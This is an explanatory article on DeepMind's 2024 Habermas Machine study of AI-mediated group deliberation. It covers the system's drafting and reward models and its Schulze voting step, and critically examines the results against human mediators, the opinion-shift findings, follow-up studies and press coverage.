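# The Habermas Machine: Google DeepMind's 2024 study of AI-mediated group deliberation

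## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that takes a small group's written opinions on a political question and writes a short group statement that every member might be willing to endorse. It consists of two large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. A team led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the system and described it in *Science* on 18 October 2024. The paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), reported that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided after a session with it.

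The paper has twelve authors. Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker are joint first authors, and Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield, who also hold posts at Yale Law School and the University of Oxford respectively, supervised the work. They started from the citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected citizens deliberate on a public question. France, Canada and Iceland have used assemblies for important national decisions. But assemblies are expensive and only work with limited numbers of people. Members can also be heard unequally, and some may deliberately take extreme positions to sway the result. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the problem using a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin. A mass vote includes everybody and counts them equally but doesn't require them to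 deliberate, while a well-run assembly provides equality and deliberation but can't include large numbers of people.

To get around this, the team adapted caucus mediation, a professional practice in which the mediator deals with each person privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. In the study's version, the participants never talk to each other. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. How well a machine that keeps its users apart fits that theory is contested, and *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the values built into the machine's design.

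### One round on one question

In a session of about an hour, a group of usually five people works through three questions, spending roughly 15 minutes on each. The questions concern British public policy, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16 or to privatise the National Health Service. The researchers wrote 175 questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 more in the same style, and kept about 5,500 after vetting.

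Each participant first has five minutes to privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average opinion was 65 words long, and people typically gave both a position and a reason for it. The system uses these opinions to write four candidate group statements. Participants rate how strongly they endorse each statement and, regardless of their own view, how good its argument is. They then rank the four statements, and the system combines the rankings to pick a winner.

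Everyone critiques the winning statement, again in a short private paragraph. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to produce a new set of statements, which the group also rates and ranks. Each participant then chooses between the first winner and the revised winner. The round ends with a brief survey about whether participants' views have changed. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had generated the statements.

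### Sixteen drafts and a simulated election

The Habermas Machine uses two models and a simulated election, in which no person votes, to choose each statement it shows the group. The first model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) It receives the question and all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The second model, the reward model, is a smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters. It takes one participant's opinion at a time and scores every draft by how much that person is likely to agree with it.

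The system sorts the scores into a predicted ranking for each participant, so a group of five yields five ballots over 16 drafts. It counts these ballots with a voting rule called the Schulze method and outputs only the winning draft. It repeats the procedure for each statement, so a slate of four takes 64 drafts. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe the process as voting on two levels, because the same rule counts the simulated ballots and then the real ones. After the critique stage, both models work the same way, with the critiques as additional input.

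### How the two models learned

Both models began as pretrained language models. The team trained them further on data from earlier sessions of the same kind, in which 578 groups with 2,473 participants discussed 1,630 questions. (The 2026 follow-up gives the number of participants as 2,110.) The team alternated between collecting data and training the models, so later groups judged the output of an improved system.

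Google DeepMind trained the drafting model further on group statements that participants had rated as high in quality, together with the opinions that had gone into each statement. This kind of training on examples of good output is called supervised fine-tuning.

The reward model learned from rankings. A ranking gives an order and no distances, so the team broke each one up into pairs. Someone who ranks four statements has expressed six pairwise preferences. To get from pairs to scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each statement $i$ a score $r_i$ for a particular person and sets the probability that this person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

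$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. In the usual form of this training, the penalty for a pair in which the person chose $i$ is $-\log P(i \succ j)$. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored $i$ two points higher than $j$, and about 2.13 if it scored $i$ two points lower. As a side task, the reward model was also trained to predict whether a participant had rated a statement's quality as high or low.

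Under this formula, adding a constant to all of one person's scores does not change any of the probabilities, so the scores have no common zero point across people. If a statement scores 3 for one participant and 2 for another, the first is not necessarily happier with it.

### Counting the ballots

The Schulze method avoids this problem because it uses only the order on each ballot. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), the method's users include the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation, which has elected board members with it.

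The rule compares statements two at a time. Suppose a group of five is considering the voting age. Statement A recommends lowering it to 16 for local elections, A2 recommends the same in slightly different words, and B opposes any change. The ballots are as follows.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A2 | B |
| 1 | A2 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | A2 |

If only first choices counted, A and B would tie at two votes each, with the fifth vote going to A2. Without A2, A would have won by 3 to 2, so the near-copy would have kept A from winning. Head to head, however, three of the five people rank A above B, and four rank A above A2. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) states that an option that beats every other option head to head is always the sole Schulze winner, so A wins. Removing A2 leaves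 A ahead of B by 3 to 2, and removing A instead leaves A2 ahead of B by the same margin.

Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that had it because a model that drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce some that are nearly the same. But Chooi and colleagues point out that the property covers only exact clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. If even one voter ranked B between A and A2, the guarantee would no longer apply to the example.

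The example also shows that a bare majority can decide the result. The two people who put B first lose to the other three, and would lose by the same margin even if they found A intolerable, because ballots don't record how strongly anyone feels. Chooi and colleagues think this makes the rule poorly suited to finding common ground.

Sometimes no option beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories. Each victory has a strength, such as its margin, and a chain has the strength of its weakest victory. One option finishes ahead of another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. In an example from *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, $b$ beats $a$ with strength 4, $a$ beats $c$ with strength 12, and $c$ beats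 $b$ with strength 10. The chain from $a$ to $b$ through $c$ has strength 10, while the strongest chain from $b$ to $a$ has strength 4, so $a$ finishes ahead of $b$ despite losing to it head to head.

### The 2022 predecessor

Much of this design was already in place two years earlier. In the system of Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model also drafted 16 candidates, and a reward model also predicted how far each person would agree. The main difference lay in the count. Bakker and colleagues treated predicted agreement as a quantity that one can compare between people and combined the quantities with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual utilities into a single value for the group:

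$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain average. At $\alpha = 1$ it is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the least satisfied person's agreement counts.

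The choice of rule can change the winner. For example, three people might have predicted scores of 7, 4 and 3 for one statement and 4, 5 and 4 for another. The first statement has the higher average, with a total of 14 against 13, only because one person rates it so highly. The second wins if only the least satisfied person counts, or if the three vote, since two of them prefer it. The 2026 follow-up objects to the older approach for a similar reason: it assumes that different people's strength of feeling can be measured on the same scale, and it may reward participants who exaggerate. But when Bakker and colleagues tried different values of $\alpha$ on real groups, they found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with the results.

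In a randomly chosen example from the 2022 paper, participants considered whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some lower ones reduced and better enforced, another wanted slower driving because of pollution and deaths, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near schools and other places with many pedestrians, and that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. This statement included the second participant's reasons but left out the demand for lower limits.

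More than 70% of the time, participants in the 2022 study preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model working only from a prompt. In 65% of cases, they also preferred their favourite of the system's statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions. This second comparison is a weaker test than it sounds, because the members had not written their opinions to win over a group.

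For some statements, the researchers withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling participants. The excluded members' agreement with these statements was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the other members', but the two groups rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements appealed to members partly because they drew on those members' opinions, and not only because they were agreeably written.

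### Which parts of the system matter

For the 2024 paper, the team tested the components by removing them (ablation) with three cohorts that together completed 1,047 rounds. Tessler and colleagues reported in the 2026 follow-up that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the vote count together, contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. In the 2022 study, by contrast, fine-tuning the drafting model raised agreement more (a coefficient of 0.40 in the statistical model) than adding the selection step did (0.12). The 2022 and 2024 studies used different training data and counted preferences differently, so comparing them does not show why selection contributed more in the later one.

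*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also gives some reason for caution. It reports an automated test of a version of the Habermas Machine running on Gemma 2 9B, a small openly available Google model, with between 1 and 50 candidate statements. Adding candidates did not clearly improve the results. On the main measure, where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty. A simpler best-of-N method, which also chooses among several drafts, did better throughout. But language models computed these scores, while the 2024 finding rests on the judgements of the people whose opinions went into the statements, and the system is meant to produce statements those people endorse.

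After the critique stage, participants in the three main cohorts chose the revised winner over the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have done so merely because it came later, or because they had put work into it. To test this, the team ran a further experiment in which everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Groups ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the critiques explained part of the preference.

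The team also compared its reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that was given a prompt but no special training. The reward model did better, which Tessler and colleagues attributed mainly to its training on human preference data for exactly this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do.

### The seven evaluation experiments

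The team ran seven evaluation experiments, all with adult UK residents, and registered the sample sizes and main analyses in advance. Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited a sample that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

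The abstract gives a total of 5,734 participants, but far fewer took part in any one comparison, and only 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. The article does not itemise the total. The samples in the table, plus the 2,473 people in the training data and a separate set of 155 outside raters, add up to 5,576.

| Experiment | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main cohorts 1, 2 and 3 (three experiments) | 1,692 in all | Test the system's components, and its performance on topics absent from training |
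| Critique exclusion | 245 | Compare revised statements with and without the critiques as input |
| Opinion exposure | 372 | Measure what happens when people read each other's opinions without a mediator |
| Human mediator | 439 | Compare the system's statements with those of human mediators |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Repeat the procedure with a demographically representative sample |

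## The test against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in a separate experiment. They recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of up to six and randomly chose one member of each group to act as mediator. The other 364 participants judged the statements.

The mediators were ordinary participants from the same pool as everyone else. The researchers trained them to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus for every statement that their group preferred, worth up to about half of their base pay. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the mediators as untrained, which understates their preparation. The machine's training was far more extensive. According to the explainer, the team fine-tuned the drafting model in three stages, each time on roughly 5,000 examples, and kept only machine-written statements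 that people rated above 5 out of 7 for quality on average.

Each group discussed four questions, one more than in the standard session. For each question, the members saw one statement from the machine and one from their mediator. They ranked the two statements, and rated each on its quality and on how strongly they endorsed it. There was no critique phase, so the test compared only first drafts and did not measure how well a person could revise a statement after reading the group's critiques.

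In the standard procedure, the researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the statements. Tessler and colleagues do not say in the article whether these 75 groups knew which statement was the machine's. This could matter because people may judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests that people might be less willing to endorse a machine's proposal than a person's because they see the machine as neutral and without strategic motives. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's output even when it is better than a person's, would also work against the machine. Neither effect would have changed the result if the members could not tell the statements apart.

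### What a 56% preference amounts to

Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 364 participants each judged four pairs, so this figure is based on at most 1,456 choices.

These choices are not independent, because each person made several. The team therefore also used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for such clustering. The estimated probability of preferring the machine's statement was 0.575, with an interval from 0.535 to 0.614. The interval excludes 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the machine's lead. But even at the top of the interval, people would prefer the human mediator's statement in almost four choices out of ten.

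A majority vote somewhat amplifies a small individual preference. If each of five members independently had a 56% chance of preferring the machine's statement, a majority would prefer it about 61% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because members of a real group read the same two statements and their choices are probably not independent. It implies that a majority would still prefer the statement written by an amateur in a few minutes in about two rounds out of five.

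The ratings also favoured the machine. Tessler and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio divides the odds for the machine's statements by the odds for the mediators'. If half of the ratings of the mediators' statements were "agree" or higher, the odds would be 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.36 would then put about 58% of the ratings of the machine's statements at that level, and 1.54 would put about 61% there. The explainer on LessWrong concludes that the machine "slightly outperforms" human mediators, which is a fair description of all three results.

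In the 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues, the earlier system won more than 65% of its comparisons with the members' own opinions. The Habermas Machine won 56% of its comparisons with the mediators, who, unlike those members, were writing for the whole group with money at stake. The lower figure is what one would expect if the mediators' effort helped, but it doesn't measure how much, because the two studies used different systems and different ways of choosing the statements.

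### The length problem

The machine's statements averaged 125.9 words, about 20% more than the mediators' average of 105. The team had refined its methods for getting mediators to write more over several pilot tests and run additional checks on whether they complied, but the gap remained. Length affected all three of the participants' measures: the rankings, the endorsement ratings and the quality ratings.

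An extra 21 words is about one more sentence, enough to include another member's reason or a qualification that somebody wanted. Length can also make a text seem more thorough than it is. Training may have biased the machine toward longer statements, since its reward model was trained on people's rankings, which were influenced by length.

The usual way to correct for length is to add it to the regression, which then estimates the difference between statements of equal length. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine kept its advantage in endorsement after this correction. Endorsement is the measure closest to the purpose of a group statement, because it records whether each participant personally agreed with the statement.

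In the article, however, they make this claim only for endorsement, not for quality, where the machine's lead had been larger, or for the rankings, which produced the 56%. Some of that preference may therefore be a preference for longer statements. The correction for length could also be too strict. If a statement is longer because it covers more of what the members wrote, the correction removes part of a real advantage. A cleaner test would have held both writers to the same number of words.

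### Outside raters and the question of fairness

The team also asked 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions to judge the statements on nine scales. Each statement's score was the average of five raters' scores. The table gives the differences that Tessler and colleagues describe in the article. A positive coefficient means that the machine's statements scored higher on that scale, and P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of statement were equal.

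| What the raters judged | Coefficient | P |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | 0.449 | 0.001 |
| Illogical | −0.26 | 0.022 |
| Captures the majority's perspective | 0.225 | 0.037 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | −0.226 | 0.028 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference | |
| Includes the minority view | No significant difference | |
| Polarising | No significant difference | |

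The result for clarity and information is the strongest. The other three significant results are less secure than they look, because testing more scales makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. With nine independent scales and no real differences, there would be a 37% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. The published P values follow directly from the test statistics, with no adjustment for this. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006. Only the result for clarity and information would remain significant.

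The article is inconsistent about fairness. On its summary page, Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine's statements higher. In the results section, they report no statistical difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions.

The most likely explanation is that the summary page refers to a different scale, which measured whether a statement represented its writer's own opinion. The machine did better than the human mediators on that scale, and in their follow-up paper Tessler and colleagues describe its statements as seeming more impartial than the human ones. But a writer can keep their own view out of a statement and still summarise the group unfairly, for instance by leaving out what one member said. The ratings showed no reliable difference on the two scales most relevant to fairness, which were fair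 summary and inclusion of the minority view.

The outside ratings don't support a claim that the machine was fairer than the human mediators. They don't prove the two were equally fair either, since a test with 155 raters could miss a small difference. The team separately measured how much weight the machine's statements gave to minority opinions, but made no comparison with human mediators, so that measurement can't show which was fairer.

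Later accounts differ on this point. prog.world's *Artificial intelligence tool helps people with opposing views find common ground*, a translation of a *Nature* news report, lists fairness among the machine's advantages. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* follows the results section, describing the machine's statements as clearer and better at presenting the majority position, but not significantly different from the human mediators' statements in including the minority position.

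### Who compared what

The abstract of Tessler and colleagues' paper could easily lead readers to make two further mistakes. A single sentence gives the number of participants as 5,734 and reports that they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated the AI's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased.

About 6% of the study's participants (364 of 5,734) compared the machine with human mediators. Most of the others never saw a statement by a human mediator.

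The same sentence also suggests that the people in the discussions rated the statements for clarity and bias. They rated endorsement and quality, but the 155 outsiders rated clarity, information and whose opinion a statement represented. Sætra seems to have read the abstract that way. He writes that participants tended to see the machine's statements as more neutral and less biased, and he worries that people who trust a machine's neutrality will examine its statements less critically. This may well happen, but the outsiders' ratings are not evidence that the discussants trusted the machine's neutrality.

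The translated *Nature* report makes a smaller error in giving the result as 56% of participants. The figure is a share of choices, and the same person could prefer the machine on one question and the mediator on the next. The Harvard summary correctly gives it as 56% "of cases".

### What revision adds

The contest with human mediators had no critique phase, so it did not test the machine's revision of its statement. In the three main cohorts, members preferred the revised winner 64% to 68% of the time, with confidence intervals spanning 62% to 71%. This preference was larger and more consistent than the preference for the machine over a mediator, and it held after the team controlled for length.

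The team ran the critique-exclusion experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups, to rule out effort justification, the tendency to like something more because one has worked for it. The groups ranked statements that drew on the critiques higher than statements that did not (a coefficient of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12), even though both came equally late and followed the same amount of work. This is better evidence than the 64% to 68% result, because the two sets of statements differed only in whether the machine had seen the critiques.

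The changes can be slight. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the team compared several versions of the system. The winning first statement mostly opposed compulsion, while acknowledging its possible benefits. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had mentioned. The revised statements written after the critiques all differed from this one only in minor details. A single session can't show how typical this is, but a preference for the revised statement doesn't necessarily mean that the machine found a new compromise.

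If participants had compared the machine's revised statements with the mediators' first drafts, they would probably have chosen the machine's more than 56% of the time. That comparison would have been unfair unless the mediators could also revise their drafts, and the critiques might have helped them just as much.

### Professionals and live discussion

The experiment does not show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. Much of a professional's skill lies in asking people why they hold a position, finding out what they would give up, and returning with a new offer. The study's mediators could do none of this, since they worked from written opinions and produced one short text. A professional might do no better than they did at the same task, but might do much better if allowed to talk to the participants.

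The team also did not test live facilitation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. Christopher Summerfield, a co-author, described a related test in The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024). When the team submitted silly messages unrelated to the question, the model largely ignored them. This keeps irrelevant material out of a statement, but a facilitator would also bring the participant back to the subject. Summerfield also said that the tool was "never going to replace face-to-face deliberation", in which people often develop empathy and mutual understanding whatever text they end up with.

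Some evidence on live facilitation comes from a different system, an AI mediator on Stanford University's platform for deliberative polling, where participants do talk to each other. In a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, which Tessler and colleagues cite in their follow-up paper, participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators on several points, including whether the discussion had been valuable and whether it had considered opposing arguments. Tessler and colleagues also suggest having a human facilitator edit the Habermas Machine's drafts before the group sees them, which the 2024 experiment did not test.

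The result also depends on the system tested. The team collected its data between January and August 2023 using Chinchilla, a language model far less capable than today's. A machine built now might beat the same mediators by a wider margin.

Tessler and colleagues write that the main opportunity is deliberation that is quick, fair and possible at scale, rather than the machine's "potentially 'superhuman' mediation". The machine wrote a statement within seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. In the follow-up, they describe human mediators as "competitive with the AI" in groups of up to five, and argue that the machine would have the advantage with a hundred or a thousand opinions, which no person could combine. They have not tested groups of that size, and they warn that the same procedure might produce short, bland statements with little substance at that scale.

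## How far opinions moved, and how the press reported it

People can prefer the machine's statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues measured opinion change separately. They showed participants a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high", and asked them to rate their agreement on a seven-point scale before the first round and again after the last.

The researchers turned the answers into a measure called group agreement, the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. If $a$ of the $n$ members agree to any extent and $d$ disagree, the score is

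$$G = 100 \times \frac{|a-d|}{n}$$

| Split in a group of five | Group agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100 |
| 4 to 0, one neutral | 80 |
| 4 to 1 | 60 |
| 3 to 1, one neutral | 40 |
| 3 to 2 | 20 |
| 2 to 2, one neutral | 0 |

### One switch in five discussions

When a member of the minority joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points. The average rises in the three main cohorts were 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 overall. Leaving neutral answers aside, that equals one such switch in every five group discussions, or one person in 25. This is a net figure, so more people may have switched, with some switches cancelling others out.

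The measure is coarse. A move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts in full, but a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" doesn't count. If one member of a three-person majority joins the two-person minority, the score stays at 20 even though the group now leans the other way.

In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This is largely the same effect as the cohort's 8.6-point shift, counted in a way that makes it look larger. If every additional unanimous group had started with a single dissenter, those dissenters' switches alone would account for about 6 of the 8.6 points. A group counted as unanimous if all its members were on the same side, even if one agreed strongly and another just barely.

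In surveys at the end of each round, participants reported that their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases, had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Since the net number of people changing sides was small, most of the reported movement either stayed on one side of the issue or cancelled out.

In the same surveys, participants said 66.6% of the time that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. If both percentages cover the same answers, at least 27% of the answers came from people who had not changed their view but preferred the machine's wording of it.

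Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' initial views. They take this as a sign that a good statement allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who has already moved toward the group will find its statement easier to endorse.

### What the control left out

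The team tested whether people changed their views only because the statements told them what others thought. They recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated each other's written opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement within these groups did not rise (the estimate was a fall of half a point, with a standard error of one point), and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant.

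This control also tests whether random changes in people's answers caused the rise in the main cohorts. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice. In a group split 3 to 2, a single random switch can raise the score but can't lower it, while in a unanimous group it can only lower it. If random switches had caused the rise, they should have caused one in the control too.

But participants in the control lacked much more than the AI. They had no shared text to vote on, criticise or see revised, and they couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment did not compare the machine with a conversation. On the summary page, Tessler and colleagues write that convergence did not occur when discussants "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which could easily give the impression that the experiment made this comparison.

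In an exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators, the team found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They conclude that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than from anything distinctive about the AI. The LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplementary materials, also reports that the machine and the human mediators raised group agreement about equally.

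This evidence also has weaknesses, because the analysis covers the rounds in which the mediators did best, and members had read the machine's statement in those rounds too. A better experiment would give some groups only a human mediator and others only the machine, then compare how far opinions moved in each. For now, the evidence suggests that amateurs following the same procedure could produce much of the effect.

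### Nine questions in three hours

The virtual citizens' assembly met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, with the representative sample of 200 UK residents discussing three questions in each session. Citizens' assemblies normally include expert testimony and a fact-finding phase, but this one had neither, so participants could draw only on their own knowledge and the machine's statements. Group agreement rose as it had in the other cohorts.

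All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The team found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | P < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | P < 0.001 |
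| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | P < 0.05 |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory, and of the nine questions, only the results for prisons and asylum would clearly remain significant after correction for multiple testing. Even so, support for easier asylum rose by 12 points, from a minority to a narrow majority, which is a large change for a one-hour session.

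Separate groups may have moved the same way because people who reason freely about a question tend toward the same answer, as Habermas proposed, or because the machine pushed them. To check whether the machine had pushed them, the team placed each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the share of each group's statements that lay further toward "agree" than the group's median opinion. If the machine had been pushing people, groups with a larger share of these statements should have moved further toward agreement.

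The team found no significant association (a coefficient of 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, so some influence remains possible. The measure is also noisy, which makes a real association harder to detect. When the team placed participants' own opinions on such a line, the positions correlated at only 0.64 with the participants' ratings. Even a statement exactly at the median might persuade people, for instance by wording one side's reasons better than the other's.

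Tessler and colleagues nevertheless write on the summary page that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test does not rule out bias, but it is somewhat reassuring, particularly since support rose both for easier asylum and for encouraging national pride, which tend to appeal to different sides of politics.

### A later test with live conversation

In June 2026 another team at Google DeepMind, Parisi, Thain and colleagues, published *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a study in which the participants did talk to each other. The 879 participants helped divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three chatted by text for five minutes about how to split a budget between three of the charities, and each member entered a preferred split before and after the chat. Every group did this three times, under different conditions.

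The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for how closely several people's ratings match, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Groups that agreed more had a greater say in the final donation, so participants had a reason to agree.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three commercial models given only a simple instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, compared groups that had no facilitator with groups facilitated by one of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised the discussion. The other had a list of common failures, such as agreeing too early without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

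AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus in either experiment. The estimated effects were positive, but the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91, which left little room for improvement. Participants nonetheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it made sure everyone was heard. Their ratings after each round don't support that explanation. On average, they rated "I felt heard and understood" 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The facilitators also did not make the members' shares of the conversation noticeably more equal.

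The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator was watching for failures, and 3.8 points less when it was summarising. With three charities in each round, the average share is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators kept repeating splits participants had proposed, which turned some unusual proposals into reference points for everyone else. This analysis was exploratory too.

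These results don't contradict the 2024 study, because the tasks differ too much. Parisi and colleagues used prompted general-purpose models instead of a specially trained system, and their participants were splitting money, mostly without strong disagreements. Above all, their control groups could already talk, so a facilitator had much less to contribute than one that is the only link between five people writing in private.

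However, the 2026 study gives a reason not to treat satisfaction with a process as evidence that it produced agreement. Parisi and colleagues could detect the shift in donations because other groups had discussed the same charities without an AI. The citizens' assembly had no such comparison for its nine questions, so nobody can tell how far opinion on prisons or asylum would have moved without the machine.

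### Headlines and articles

Press coverage of the 2024 study sometimes exaggerated in the article itself as well as in the headline. TechRadar's *Will LLMs become the ultimate mediators for better and for worse?* opens by suggesting only that language models could mediate "in certain scenarios". It then presents the research as exploring how to solve "incendiary disputes" around the world, although the participants were UK residents who wrote privately about British policy.

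Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* has a modest headline but a much bolder first paragraph, which credits the machine with an "uncanny knack" for finding common ground in "culture war clashes". The article correctly reports that people preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, but it attributes the outside raters' judgements to the participants and does not mention that the human mediators were amateurs. It also quotes Christopher Summerfield's remark that the system was "better than humans trying to do the same job". That is accurate if the job is writing one short statement from a set of written opinions, but readers would probably take it to mean mediation in general.

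MIT Technology Review put its main caveat directly under the headline of *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*: the technology "won't replace human mediators anytime soon". It also wrote there that groups using the system made more progress in discussing contentious issues. This describes the evidence loosely, because the comparison groups had no discussion.

The *Nature* news report, as translated on prog.world, includes more criticism. It quotes Sammy McKinney, who studies deliberative democracy at the University of Cambridge and asks what deliberation loses when people have less contact with each other. Summerfield warns in the report that the machine's statements could contain extremist views if participants express them. The report describes the rise in agreement in the citizens' assembly without presenting it as a cure for political division. However, it wrongly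 includes the critique phase in its account of the contest with human mediators, so readers would think the mediators lost to a revised text.

The editor's summary that *Science* printed with the paper mistakenly says the AI left groups less divided than human mediators did, a result Tessler and colleagues do not report. A web page also called *Habermas Machine* reproduces the summary in translation. Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the AI ended up less divided than people who only read each other's opinions, but that convergence was similar when a human mediator's statement won.

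Other outlets went further. Huxley's *Habermas's Machine* stated in its headline that AI can reduce social conflicts. Madhyamam Online's *AI tool facilitates consensus in public policy debates, outperforming human mediators* joins two findings and so suggests that the machine beat people at creating consensus, though it outperformed them only in a comparison of texts. The study measured division by whether people agreed with a policy position at the end of a session. Tessler and colleagues report nothing about hostility between opposing camps, or about whether anyone still held the new position a week later.

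### The researchers' claims and later retellings

Journalists could find strong language in the paper itself. On the summary page, Tessler and colleagues describe their approach as "time-efficient, fair, scalable" and superior to human mediators "on key dimensions". In the discussion section, they call the results the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that AI can mediate deliberation "at scale", although the largest group they tested had five members. The discussion also describes the human mediators as nonprofessional, and the results section acknowledges that convergence may come from the procedure. Neither caveat appears in the abstract or on the summary page, which are the parts most people read.

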